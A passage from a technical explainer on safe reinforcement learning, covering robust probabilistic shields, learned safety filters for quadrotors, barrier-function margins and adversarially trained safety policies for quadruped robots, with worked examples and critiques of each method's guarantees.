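In the fourth step, let β(s) be the worst-case probability of breaking the rule from state s if the agent acts as safely as it can. It is 1 if the agent has already broken the rule. Otherwise it satisfies

β(s) = min over a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[β(s′)],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that fit the intervals for action a, and s′ is the next state. A computer solves this by starting with a rough guess and applying the formula repeatedly. For rules about sequences of events, the state must also include a memory of what has happened so far.

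If β at the starting state is above the limit, no shield exists, because even the most careful policy might break the rule too often. Otherwise the agent starts with a budget equal to the limit. Whenever it acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each of these budgets must be at least β for that state, and their expected value under the worst probabilities must be no more than the current budget.

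Suppose the delivery robot passes two staircases on one trip, each with a worst-case fall probability of 3%, and can also take a safe detour around either. A shield with a 5% threshold for each action lets it pass both every time, for a total risk of 5.9%. With a budget of 5%, the robot may pass the first staircase. If it falls, the trip has used up a full violation, so the budget b for continuing has to satisfy

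0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × b ≤ 0.05.

This leaves b at about 2.1%, so the robot may pass the second staircase with a probability of at most 69% and otherwise takes the detour.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield applies its budget to probabilities rather than single actions, so it still allows the short route on some trips after 50 clean trips. The route's worst-case risk is 7.1%, so the robot can take it on up to 70% of trips and stay within the 5% limit. A shield that blocks whole actions would rule out the short route and lose the extra reward from it.

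### What the theorems guarantee

By the soundness theorem, every policy that the shield permits keeps the probability of a violation below the limit if all the true probabilities lie within their intervals. This holds during and after training, for any learning algorithm. The agent also never gets stuck, because at least one permitted choice always remains. If the intervals have an overall confidence of 95%, so does the guarantee.

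The near-optimality theorem guarantees that for every policy that is safe in the true environment, the shield permits one that earns almost as much reward. The difference shrinks as the intervals get narrower. If the shield uses a simplified model, the theorem also requires each history in that model to match only one history in the true environment.

This second bound is numerically weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 5%, and every distribution in the learned model within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, the bound allows a loss of about 90% of the maximum possible, even with no other sources of error. To reduce this to 10%, the designers would need billions of samples of a single action that makes the robot slip one time in ten.

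### Streaming, bombs and ghosts

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in three environments, each in two variants:

- In Media Streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty. In the basic version it may use the fast connection at most 50 times in 100 steps, and the rule has to hold with probability 0.5.
- In Color Bomb Gridworld, the agent moves around a grid of 15 × 15 squares and slips on a tenth of its moves. In one variant it has to avoid all bombs with probability 0.5. In the other it may touch a bomb but then has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more, with probability 0.99.
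- In Pacman, the agent collects coins while a ghost chases it. It has to avoid the ghost with probability 0.95, or 0.5 in a variant where it sometimes moves in the wrong direction. The shield ignores the coins, which leaves 4,624 states. With the coins, each position of Pacman and the ghost could occur with up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins.

They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and built the intervals with an overall confidence of 0.95. For comparison, they computed one shield from the true probabilities and one from point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact. All results are averages over three random seeds.

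The robust shields met the required level of safety whenever they could be built. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist, as in the slippery version of Pacman. When a shield did exist, the agent was safer than required and earned less reward. With more samples, its reward came close to what it earned with the true probabilities.

The point-estimate shields often earned good rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety with small and medium samples. The delivery robot example shows why. With q = 0.2, ten trials contain no fall 11% of the time. A shield based on point estimates then sets the risk of the short route to zero, while the Clopper-Pearson interval still extends to 31%.

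These experiments confirm the theorem only roughly. In four of the six variants, a policy is allowed to break the rule half the time, which would be unacceptable on a staircase. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if all 45 episodes across the three seeds were safe, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the violation rate would be 7.9%, which is too high to confirm a required safety level of 95%, let alone 99%. At those levels, the assurance comes from the proof.

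### Where the samples come from

The simulator is the weakest part of the method. The gridworld has 225 squares and five actions, which make 1,125 pairs, so collecting 20,000 samples of each takes 22.5 million moves, some of them next to a bomb. In a simulator, these moves take only computing time. A real robot with q = 0.2 would fall about 40 times while collecting 200 samples of the short route. If the designers already have a simulator accurate enough to learn the probabilities from, they already know much about the environment. The theorem applies to the real building only if the simulator has the same probabilities.

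Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) object in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that collecting the data first ignores safety while the data is being collected. Their agent knows in advance which transitions are possible, and it learns the intervals for their probabilities while it explores. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the intervals and recomputes the shield.

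A cautious shield can block the exploration that would make it less cautious. If the robot never passes the stairs, the interval for q never shrinks and the route stays closed, even if it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, which leaves an average of five unprotected steps in an episode of 100.

The experiments covered five environments, with 100 repetitions each. In one, called gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Without a shield, the agent's policy at the end of training was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, but the average reward dropped from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield based on the true probabilities, the reward was 19.9.

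In another test, an aircraft had to avoid a second plane, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes even though the shield's threshold for each decision was 5%. Early in training, the agent found an imperfect route that looked safer than the alternatives because the agent had more data about it. Later versions of the shield kept the agent on that route. When no action meets the threshold, this shield permits those closest to the safest one, which happened most of the time in the aircraft test. The default intervals in these tests have no statistical guarantee, and intervals with one were sometimes too wide to be useful.

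The tests also show that a shield can permit unsafe choices when its planning horizon is too short. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. Shields with horizons of up to 75 steps permitted the more rewarding road, where 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, while shields with a 100-step horizon blocked it.

The robot could collect the data more safely by using a violation budget, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test this. It could mix the short route with one already known to be safe, as S-OPS does. With no samples, the interval for q runs from 0 to 1, so a 5% limit would allow the short route on 5% of trips, and 50 samples would take about 1,000 trips.

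### An attacker outside the intervals

The adversary in a robust MDP can change the probabilities at every step in response to everything the agent has done. The soundness theorem therefore covers a saboteur who waxes the floor whenever the robot approaches and dries it afterwards, as long as q stays within its interval.

But the intervals measure how much the robot still has to learn about a fixed floor, not how much an attacker can change it. The shield allows for a q of up to 1.8% after 200 clean trips, but only up to about 0.02% after 20,000. It therefore tolerates less interference as the robot collects more data, and an attacker who raises q to 20% breaks the guarantee in either case. To cover such an attack, the designers would have to extend the interval to 20% by hand and keep it there however much data comes in. The robot could then take the short route on at most a quarter of its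 trips.

An attacker who can edit the samples can mislead the shield without changing the floor. As with the edited trip log, enough false entries make the shield allow the short route, however slippery it is. The 95% confidence level applies only to samples that have not been tampered with, so poisoning requires a separate defence. A shield also looks up the permitted actions for the state indicated by the sensors, so a false reading can produce the wrong list of actions.

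An attacker may also create a situation that the model treats as impossible, such as an open lift shaft where the plan shows a wall. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies shields whose assumptions fail in this way. In one experiment, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they occurred together after training, a shield that had worked in every training run failed in every test.

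When the program detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what has happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield can still satisfy the original rule, the program weakens the rule too. In the mine, the pump now only has to run if there is no methane. The repaired shield satisfied this weaker rule in all tests.

Results were similar in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. In the tests, once the oxygen fell to a certain level, it ran out twice as fast as the model assumed. The original shield failed, while the repaired one always kept the submarine supplied with oxygen but no longer required it to reach every diver.

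A repair can begin only after the program has seen the assumption fail, which is too late if the first failure causes a fall down a lift shaft. The new shield also relies on new assumptions. To ensure that the pump eventually clears the water, Georgescu and colleagues assume that the mine will repeatedly be free of methane for two steps in a row. A saboteur who keeps methane in the mine could stop the pump permanently and flood the mine. Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work.

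## A quadrotor that learns to fly near the ground

Repairing a shield after its model has failed can't undo a crash. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) wanted the machine to retreat as soon as its measurements began to contradict the model. They tested this on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, that learned to fly as low as ten centimetres above the ground. In one test, a fan blew at the vehicle while it learned.

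The system is a safety filter, the continuous-control counterpart of a shield. It passes the learner's commands to the motors until a different command is needed for safety.

### Thrust against an unknown force

The framework describes a vehicle by the equation

x′ = f(x, u, d),

where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, u is the command and d is the disturbance. The designers know f but not d, which stands for everything that f leaves out, such as the way air behaves close to the floor. Fisac and colleagues assume that d is a fixed function of the state, d(x), and that it never jumps.

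In their experiments the state consists of altitude and vertical velocity, and the command is a motor thrust between 0 and 1. The upward acceleration, in m/s², is

k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x).

The values of k and k₀ come from running the motors with the drone on a scale. The drone must not touch the floor or the ceiling, which is 2.8 m up.

How low the drone can safely go depends on how fast it is sinking. Suppose that full thrust accelerates it upwards at 5 m/s² without any disturbance, and that the disturbance d can add anything between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s². In the worst case the drone brakes at 3.5 m/s², so from a descent at 2 m/s it needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m to stop. That leaves 0.43 m to spare if it starts braking at an altitude of 1 m, but at 0.5 m it may hit the ground even at full thrust.

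Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for doing this calculation for every state at once. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the vehicle away from the floor and the ceiling, and the disturbance tries to drive it into them. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearer of the two, with a negative value for a vehicle that has gone past it. The value of the game is

V(x) = min over β, max over u, min over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)),

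where β is a strategy that lets the disturbance react to the controller's commands as it gives them. V(x) is therefore the smallest clearance that the controller can guarantee, which is 0.43 m in the example. To find it, a computer sets V equal to l at every point of a grid and works backwards in time. It lowers V wherever even the best command cannot stop the worst disturbance from pushing the vehicle towards a lower value.

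The safe set contains all states where V is at least zero. While V is positive, the filter leaves the learner's commands unchanged. When V reaches zero, the filter replaces the learner's command with the one that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. Close to the floor, that command is full thrust. If the bound on d is correct, the vehicle never leaves the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm does.

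Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only has to hold along one contour of V between the vehicle and the edge of the safe set. Suppose the bound is correct wherever the guaranteed clearance is exactly 20 cm, but wrong closer to the floor. A drone with more clearance than that can still stay safe forever if the filter steps in at the 20 cm contour. However, it is difficult to know which contour to trust.

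### Learning the force in flight

Fisac and colleagues estimate d from flight data, because a bound that is too wide leaves the learner little room and one that is too narrow may be wrong. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at neighbouring states are closely related. Each measurement of d is the difference between the drone's actual acceleration and the acceleration the model predicted. The Gaussian process uses these measurements to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for d at every state, including states the drone has never visited. The new bound extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, and is narrow where the drone has flown a lot and wide elsewhere.

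At any one state, this interval contains the true d with 95% probability, provided that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well. The probability that the intervals at many states all contain the true d is lower, as it is for the intervals behind a robust shield.

Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes, so the vehicle needs a faster test between updates. After each measurement, it calculates λ(x), the probability that d at its current state still lies within the bound used to compute the safe set. If λ falls below a threshold, the filter takes over even if the vehicle is in the middle of the safe set. For example, λ drops from 95% to 83% if new measurements shift the estimate of d by one standard deviation, and to 48% if they shift it by two.

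This local test guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the safe command keeps V from falling at that moment. A stronger test would calculate the probability that the bound still holds everywhere on some contour, which would also limit the risk over all future time. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so the flights used the local test.

### From free fall to steady flight

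In all the flights, the drone learned with a policy-gradient algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's weights in the direction that seems to improve its results. The policy was a simple formula that used these weights to turn position errors and velocities into thrust. A separate onboard controller kept the drone level, and motion-capture cameras measured its state.

In the first experiment, a quadrotor called the Pelican started in mid-air with every weight set to zero, so it immediately went into free fall. Its task was to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The safe set allowed for a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the online test was off. At the edge of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor.

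For a while, control there kept switching between the learner and the filter. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target. From then on, the filter intervened only during steep descents. The drone never crashed.

The filter also slowed learning, because the algorithm could learn only from the effects of its own commands. Fedorov and Candelieri (2018), in *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem*, criticise this type of override because the learner has no information about where the unsafe region is and so may keep steering towards it. They add that the abrupt changes of command can have unexpected physical effects.

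The second experiment used all parts of the system, starting with hand-tuned weights and the same cautious bound. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer fitted a Gaussian process to the data and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large because the 95% intervals from the first 10 seconds were overconfident. The online test compensated for this. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the limits of the new bound, λ fell, and the filter repeatedly stopped it from descending. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second. With this set, the drone went back to following its target and the online test stopped intervening.

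### The fan

The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor, the Hummingbird, which is more sensitive to wind. It followed a slow up-and-down path while improving on hand-tuned weights, and its safe set allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan. It stood on the floor and pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so the airflow was strongest near the ground. The drone used some of its thrust to stay level, and the model didn't include the effect of this on its vertical motion.

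Fisac and colleagues show one flight with the online test and one without. Without the test, the drone hit the ground several times, although the filter was still enforcing the safe set. The disturbance near the floor had presumably exceeded the 2 m/s² that the safe set allowed for. With the test, the drone measured the discrepancy on its way down, retreated, and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

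The comparison is good evidence that the online test can prevent a crash when the model is wrong, but one flight per condition isn't enough to show how often it would. The proof doesn't explain the success, because the theorem about the safe set doesn't apply once the disturbance exceeds its bound, and the local test gives no guarantee about the rest of the flight.

### If the fan had an operator

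Like a shield, the game covers an opponent who reacts to every command, as long as the disturbance stays within the bound. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes such a bound as part of the operating conditions under which a guarantee is meant to hold. The fan was outside these conditions but didn't react to the drone, so the experiments never tested the framework against a disturbance that was both too strong for the model and controlled by an opponent.

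The fan's effect also increased gradually towards the floor, so the drone could measure a moderate discrepancy before it reached the worst of it. An opponent could instead wait until the drone is close to the floor. Suppose the drone from the example is sinking at 2 m/s with exactly 0.57 m left when someone switches on a fan that adds 3 m/s² of downward acceleration. Full thrust then slows the drone at only 2 m/s², and it hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s. Even a perfect and instantaneous test would not help, because the drone is already using full thrust.

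An opponent could also keep the air calm while the Gaussian process collects its data. The bound would then shrink, as a robust shield's intervals do, and the drone would fly lower and faster before the attack. Fisac and colleagues suggest including time as an extra input so that old measurements count for less, but they propose this for conditions that change slowly. The Hummingbird stayed safe by giving up the lower part of its path, so an opponent with a fan could still keep it from doing a job near the floor.

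Like a shield, the filter also relies on truthful sensors. A false altitude would corrupt both V and the measurements of d.

### When the disturbance follows a known distribution

Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, prove a limit on the probability of a violation, but they start with more knowledge. The designers have a linear approximation of the dynamics and a bound on its error. They also know that the disturbance is normally distributed, with a known mean and variance. The learner explores by adding random noise to its commands. The method predicts the next state and restricts the noise so that the state will probably stay within its limits. If any noise would make a violation too likely, the method uses a cautious command instead. If the state is already outside its limits, the method uses commands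 that bring the state back.

One of their simulations is a pendulum whose speed must stay below 6 radians per second in either direction with a probability of at least η = 0.95. At each time step, the linear model can be wrong by up to 0.735, and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1. At the start of an episode, the method therefore allows exploration only if the predicted next speed is below about 5.04. At a predicted speed of 4, it can add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.56.

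Under Okawa and colleagues' theorem, the state satisfies its limits with probability η at every time step. The risk adds up over an episode, as it does with a shield's risk threshold for each action. With η = 0.95 and 100 steps, the theorem permits an average of five unsafe steps.

In 1,000 simulated episodes, the pendulum met the 95% requirement at every step, and so did a robot arm in a second set of simulations. An earlier version of the method, which ignored disturbances, did not meet the requirement. Okawa and colleagues left tests on real machines to future work.

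The guarantee fails if the distribution of the disturbance differs from the assumed one. Suppose someone gives the pendulum an additional push of 0.5 radians per second in each step. At a predicted speed of 5.04, where the next step still counts as safe enough under the method, the probability of exceeding the limit may then be 99.7%. Designers might measure the distribution of random vibrations or gusts beforehand, but an opponent has no reason to stick to it.

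### Barrier functions and their margins

A barrier function can make the override less abrupt. It is a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the filter limits how quickly the vehicle may use up what is left of it. For motion in discrete steps, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h is the drone's spare stopping distance and γ is 0.1, a drone with 1 m to spare can use up 10 cm in the next step, and one with 20 cm can use up only 2 cm. The filter picks the permitted command that is closest to the learner's.

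When the disturbance is unknown, the filter can only estimate the next state, so it subtracts a margin c from the predicted h. If c is too small, the vehicle may leave the safe set, and if c is too large, the filter may permit no command. Researchers have tried several ways to set c.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, learn the disturbance with a Gaussian process but bound the model's error with certainty instead of with 95% probability. The bound requires a known limit on how irregular the disturbance can be as a function of the state, and another on the measurement noise. They use the bound to shrink the safe set, and test the method on a simulated robot arm. The bound is only as reliable as these limits, and the first doesn't cover a disturbance that also depends on time, such as one from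 a fan switched on halfway through a flight.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, point out that Gaussian-process methods depend on a well-calibrated model. Their method needs neither a known distribution nor independent samples. The vehicle starts with a large margin that the designers know to be safe and tests smaller ones as it moves. Each candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. In their example, the score rises by 5% when the prediction error stays within the margin and falls by 45% when it doesn't. The vehicle can adopt the margin once the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if every error stays within the margin. Each error outside the margin cancels the gains from about 12 steps.

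If the risk of a large error were always 10% or more, the score would reach 20 with a probability of at most 5%, however long the vehicle kept checking. A test with a fixed number of steps would need only 29 steps without a large error, but the vehicle could not check the result early or extend the test. Reaching 20 shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point. To use this in the next step, Trakas and colleagues need a bound on how fast the risk can rise. An opponent who waits to attack until the vehicle has adopted a small margin breaks that bound. They have tested the method only in simulation.

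*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) goes furthest in allowing for an adversary. Its method raises the estimated bound on the disturbance when a measured error exceeds that bound, and lowers it slightly otherwise. The long-run share of errors above the bound then approaches a chosen rate, such as 5%, even if an adversary picks the errors one by one, as long as their size is limited. To turn this guarantee into a margin for the controller, the paper also has to assume a limit on how fast the disturbance can change.

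The guarantee holds on average over time, like that of the adaptive shields that use conformal prediction, so an adversary can concentrate the permitted errors in the moments when the drone is close to the floor. Cherenson and Panagou tested the method on a simulated quadcopter in changing wind.

### More than two state variables

Fisac and colleagues could recompute the safe set in 2 seconds because their model has only two state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. At the same speed per point, one update with six variables would take about six years. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit for grids at five or six variables. They consider Fisac and colleagues' method intractable for their own drone model, which has six variables plus two parameters for the wind.

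The heavy computation happens before the flight. The drone flies between buildings, where the wind is stronger closer to the ground, and it measures the wind much less often than it updates its commands. Its safety filter assumes that the wind will keep increasing at the highest rate the drone has recently measured, until it reaches a known maximum. In 50 simulated flights with a four-variable model, this filter led to safety violations in 2% of flights. A filter that assumed the wind would not change led to violations in 96%. A filter that always assumed the maximum wind led to none, but it kept the drone more than twice as far from its goals on average.

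For the six-variable model, Tonkens and colleagues used a learned approximation of the game, which is less reliable. In the four-variable simulations, the learned version had violations in 34% of flights. On a real drone, it was safe in all five flights, whereas a learned filter that assumed constant wind crashed in four out of five. The researchers simulated the wind in these flights by adding errors to the position readings. Their method also requires knowing in advance how strong the wind can get and how quickly it can change from place to place.

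The closest successor to the 2017 experiments is a case study by Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*. A small drone flies through a narrowing canyon, so the walls reflect more and more of the air from its rotors. A regression model predicts the disturbance over the next few steps from the recent past, and the bound is the predicted mean plus or minus three standard deviations. The program uses zonotopes instead of solving the game on a grid. Zonotopes are simple symmetric shapes that a computer can add and transform quickly. The program accepts an action only if every state the drone might reach is clear of obstacles and the drone could still get back to where it is now. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over.

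Over five flights with each version, the program accepted an average of 63.1% of the learner's actions in the canyon, compared with 24.99% when it used fixed worst-case bounds. These figures measure how much freedom the learner had, not how safe the accepted actions were. The learner also had an easier task than the Pelican, because it was trained to match the conventional controller's commands.

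The new method handles six state variables on an ordinary laptop processor, but most of the other limits remain. Motion-capture cameras still supply the true state, and the bound is proven only if the disturbance is roughly normally distributed and keeps behaving as it recently has. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say the framework could be extended to gusts of wind but does not natively support a person abruptly pushing the drone.

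## Robots trained in simulation against an artificial opponent

A robot can practise for abrupt pushes in a simulator, where a fall wastes only computing time. Several research groups train a safety policy this way against an artificial opponent, then transfer it to a real robot. The real robot's mass and motors, and the floor it moves on, never quite match the simulated ones.

The approach suits machines too complicated for exact reachability analysis. Many of the experiments use a four-legged robot, or quadruped, with 36 state variables.

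### Three networks in training

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, estimate the same kind of game value as the drone's safety filter, but with neural networks instead of a grid. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the height of the robot's body above the level that counts as a fall. The margin that the robot can guarantee from then on is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) },

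where u is the robot's command, d is the opponent's push and f(x, u, d) is the next state. As in the drone's game, the push can depend on the command.

Three networks learn together. A fallback policy chooses commands to keep the robot safe, an adversary chooses pushes to make it fall, and a safety critic estimates the margin Q(x, u, d) that the robot can still keep after a given command and push. The training loop has four steps:

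1. The fallback policy and the adversary both act in the simulator, which returns the next state x′ and its margin g(x′).
2. The critic moves Q(x, u, d) towards (1 − γ)g(x′) + γ min{g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′)}, where u′ and d′ are the next command and push, and γ is just below 1.
3. The fallback policy changes its weights to raise the critic's estimate.
4. The adversary changes its weights to lower the estimate, and takes larger steps than the fallback policy.

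The critic's update also accounts for how both policies would respond to a change in its estimates. As a result, each update takes about 1.8 times as much computation in the version Wang and colleagues recommend for large problems.

Wang and colleagues trained a controller for the Go2, a commercial quadruped, with simulated pulls of at most 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg. A person then tugged the real robot from different angles for 25 seconds. The robot stayed up even though the pulls peaked above 120 N, but it fell under weaker pulls when it used a controller from an earlier adversarial method. This is encouraging, but they give no failure rates, and a person can't repeat exactly the same pulls for two controllers.

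### What convergence promises

Training a robot and an adversary at the same time can produce a cycle in which neither improves. For example, the robot learns to brace against pushes from the left, the adversary switches to the right, and the robot switches too. In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues show when this cycle stops.

A small example shows why the adversary has to learn faster. Suppose the fallback policy has a single weight θ and the adversary a single weight ψ, and the result of the game is

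J = θ² + 3θψ + ψ²/2.

The fallback policy is trained to raise J and the adversary is trained to lower it. The adversary's best reply to any θ is ψ = −3θ, which leaves J = −3.5θ², so the best choice of θ is zero. If both follow their gradients in small steps at the same speed, they spiral away from the solution θ = ψ = 0. They converge to it only if the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the policy.

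The theorem extends this to the three networks. Their weights converge with probability 1 to a local minimax solution if they start close enough to it, the adversary learns fast enough, the critic learns slowly enough, and random errors in the gradients average out. At such a solution, no small change to the adversary's weights makes its pushes more harmful, and no small change to the fallback policy's weights helps the robot once the adversary has adjusted.

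The solution is only local, which limits what the theorem means for safety. An adversary that has perfected its pushes from the left may be unable to improve through small changes, even though a pull from behind would topple the robot. The theorem doesn't specify how close to the solution the starting weights have to be. It also doesn't establish that the robot is safe at the solution, since the best margin the robot can guarantee there may be negative.

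### Two other uses for an adversary

In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani proposed AdvEx-RL, which trains an adversary and then a safety policy, rather than training them together in a simultaneous game. The adversary controls the agent itself and learns to break the safety rules as often as it can. The safety policy learns to behave as differently from this adversary as possible while also steering towards states with a lower expected safety cost. When the agent is running, the adversary's critic predicts the cost of each action the task policy proposes. If the predicted cost is above a threshold, the safety policy takes over.

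Rahman and colleagues prove that moving away from the adversary's behaviour reduces the probability of a violation. They assume that the adversary is optimal, that it has explored the environment sufficiently, and that the agent can reach a safe state from every state, which rules out traps. The first two assumptions matter because an adversary needs only one way to cause harm. If it always throws the delivery robot down the stairs, it may learn little about the lift shaft at the other end of the corridor. They reward the adversary for varied behaviour to encourage exploration, but this doesn't guarantee that it finds every danger.

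AdvEx-RL was compared with seven other methods in simulated navigation tasks while random or adversarial interference altered the agent's actions. It had the best results, with a safety score above 75% throughout. This score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, so an agent that crashes three quarters of the way through every episode would score 75%.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) train an agent against two adversaries, one that tries to make it break a safety limit and one that tries to reduce its reward. An agent that can resist one may still be vulnerable to the other. For the delivery robot, the first adversary might wax the floor by the stairs, while the second might block the long route with boxes.

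Their method also learns two policies. The safety policy identifies the states from which the agent can stay safe against any permitted disturbance. In those states, the task policy maximises its worst-case reward using only actions that keep the agent safe. In other states, a violation may be unavoidable, so the task policy copies the safety policy to keep any violation as small as possible.

Li and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the optimal policies when the states and actions are finite and every step is carried out exactly. This is stronger than local convergence, but the practical algorithm, the dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), replaces the exact steps with neural networks. They report that in benchmark tests DRAC achieved high rewards and persistent safety with no adversary and with either of the two adversaries, and that it outperformed all the methods they compared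 it with.

### Checking each command

The fallback policy can keep a robot upright, but a separate task policy delivers the parcels. A safety filter checks the task policy's commands.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, use networks trained with MAGICS for this. Their filter runs on the robot 50 times a second:

1. The task policy proposes a command.
2. The filter simulates the worst reply that the learned adversary can find, and the critic estimates the margin that would remain.
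3. If the margin is large enough, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest command that the critic rates as safe enough.
5. If it finds none, the fallback policy takes over.

"Large enough" is defined by the rule for barrier functions, which lets a command use up only a set fraction of the current margin, even after the opponent's worst simulated response.

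This filter looks one step ahead and relies on the critic for everything after that. In 2024, Duy Nguyen and colleagues introduced a gameplay filter, which simulates whole trajectories under disturbance before it decides.

### Jumping a gap

A filter that only prevents accidents can also prevent the robot from doing its job. For example, a quadruped in front of a gap is safest if it never jumps. But if the filter only requires the robot to reach the far side, it may land in a position from which it is bound to fall.

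Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, solve this by training two critics in sequence. The first learns which states on the far side allow the robot to remain safe forever. The second learns which states allow the robot to reach one of those safe states. It counts all other states on the far side as failures, so a crash landing doesn't count as an arrival.

They tested the filter in September 2026 on a simulated Go2 with a gap of 25 cm. The task policy could only walk towards the far side, so any jump had to come from the filter's changes to its commands. Meanwhile, a learned adversary pushed the robot's torso with up to 30 N, in any direction and at any point. Each filter faced 1,000 episodes:

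| Aim of the filter | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The new filter therefore made the robot useful without making it less safe. In a demonstration, a real Go2 also crossed the gap and landed safely, but Oh and colleagues report no success rate for it.

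They prove that if the critics' values are exact, the filter keeps the robot in states from which it can still succeed, whatever the permitted disturbance does. The guarantee covers almost every starting state from which success is possible, under a technical condition on borderline states. It ensures that jumping remains possible and that the robot stays safe once it has arrived, but not that the robot ever jumps.

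In the simulation, the robot failed in 13.1% of episodes even with the best filter. Some of those episodes may have begun in states from which no controller could have succeeded. The others failed because of errors in the networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Playing against another robot

Wu and colleagues, also in September 2026, tested their filter in a contest between two Go2 quadrupeds. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one that was approaching faster is at fault.

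MAGICS first produces a filter without regard to winning. The task policies then train with the filter in place, playing against each other and against earlier versions of themselves. A policy that keeps proposing dangerous commands loses time when the filter corrects them, so it learns tactics that need fewer corrections.

Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe command and leaves every safe one unchanged, doesn't put a player at a disadvantage against a safe opponent. If two filtered policies are in equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own policy. If one player could gain by switching to another safe policy, the filter would let that policy through unchanged, so the player could already have used it in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover imperfect filters, which Wu and colleagues leave as an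 open question.

The simulation experiments compared the new method with four others. One ended training episodes at the first violation, one subtracted penalties for violations from the reward, and two, including Constrained Policy Optimization, limited the expected cost. The four others were also tested with the new filter added after training. Each of the nine resulting methods was tested in 31,200 games.

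The robots that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Robots using the next best method won 56.0%. Adding the filter to the other methods after training reduced their violations, in one case raising the share of games without violations from 69.1% to 91.5%. But their win rates changed by at most 7.4 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also looked for each method's most dangerous opponent. Against their own method, the strongest opponent won 11 more games per 100 than it lost. Against the other methods, that lead was 54 to 75 games. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the result also covers reckless play, which the theorem excludes. But all the opponents came from the same nine methods, and nobody trained a new one specifically to beat the finished robot.

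The real robot played against a person, attacking a line in ten rounds and defending it in another ten. As attacker, it scored in seven rounds and avoided safety violations in eight. As defender, it held out until time ran out in seven rounds and avoided violations in nine. The best alternative scored in five rounds and avoided violations in six as attacker, and held out in six and avoided violations in eight as defender. Ten rounds per role are too few to separate the two methods reliably, because eight safe rounds out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97% by the Clopper-Pearson method.

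As a defender, the robot trained with Constrained Policy Optimization never stopped an attack. It had no violations because it wandered across the field without challenging the person.

### When the real world has different physics

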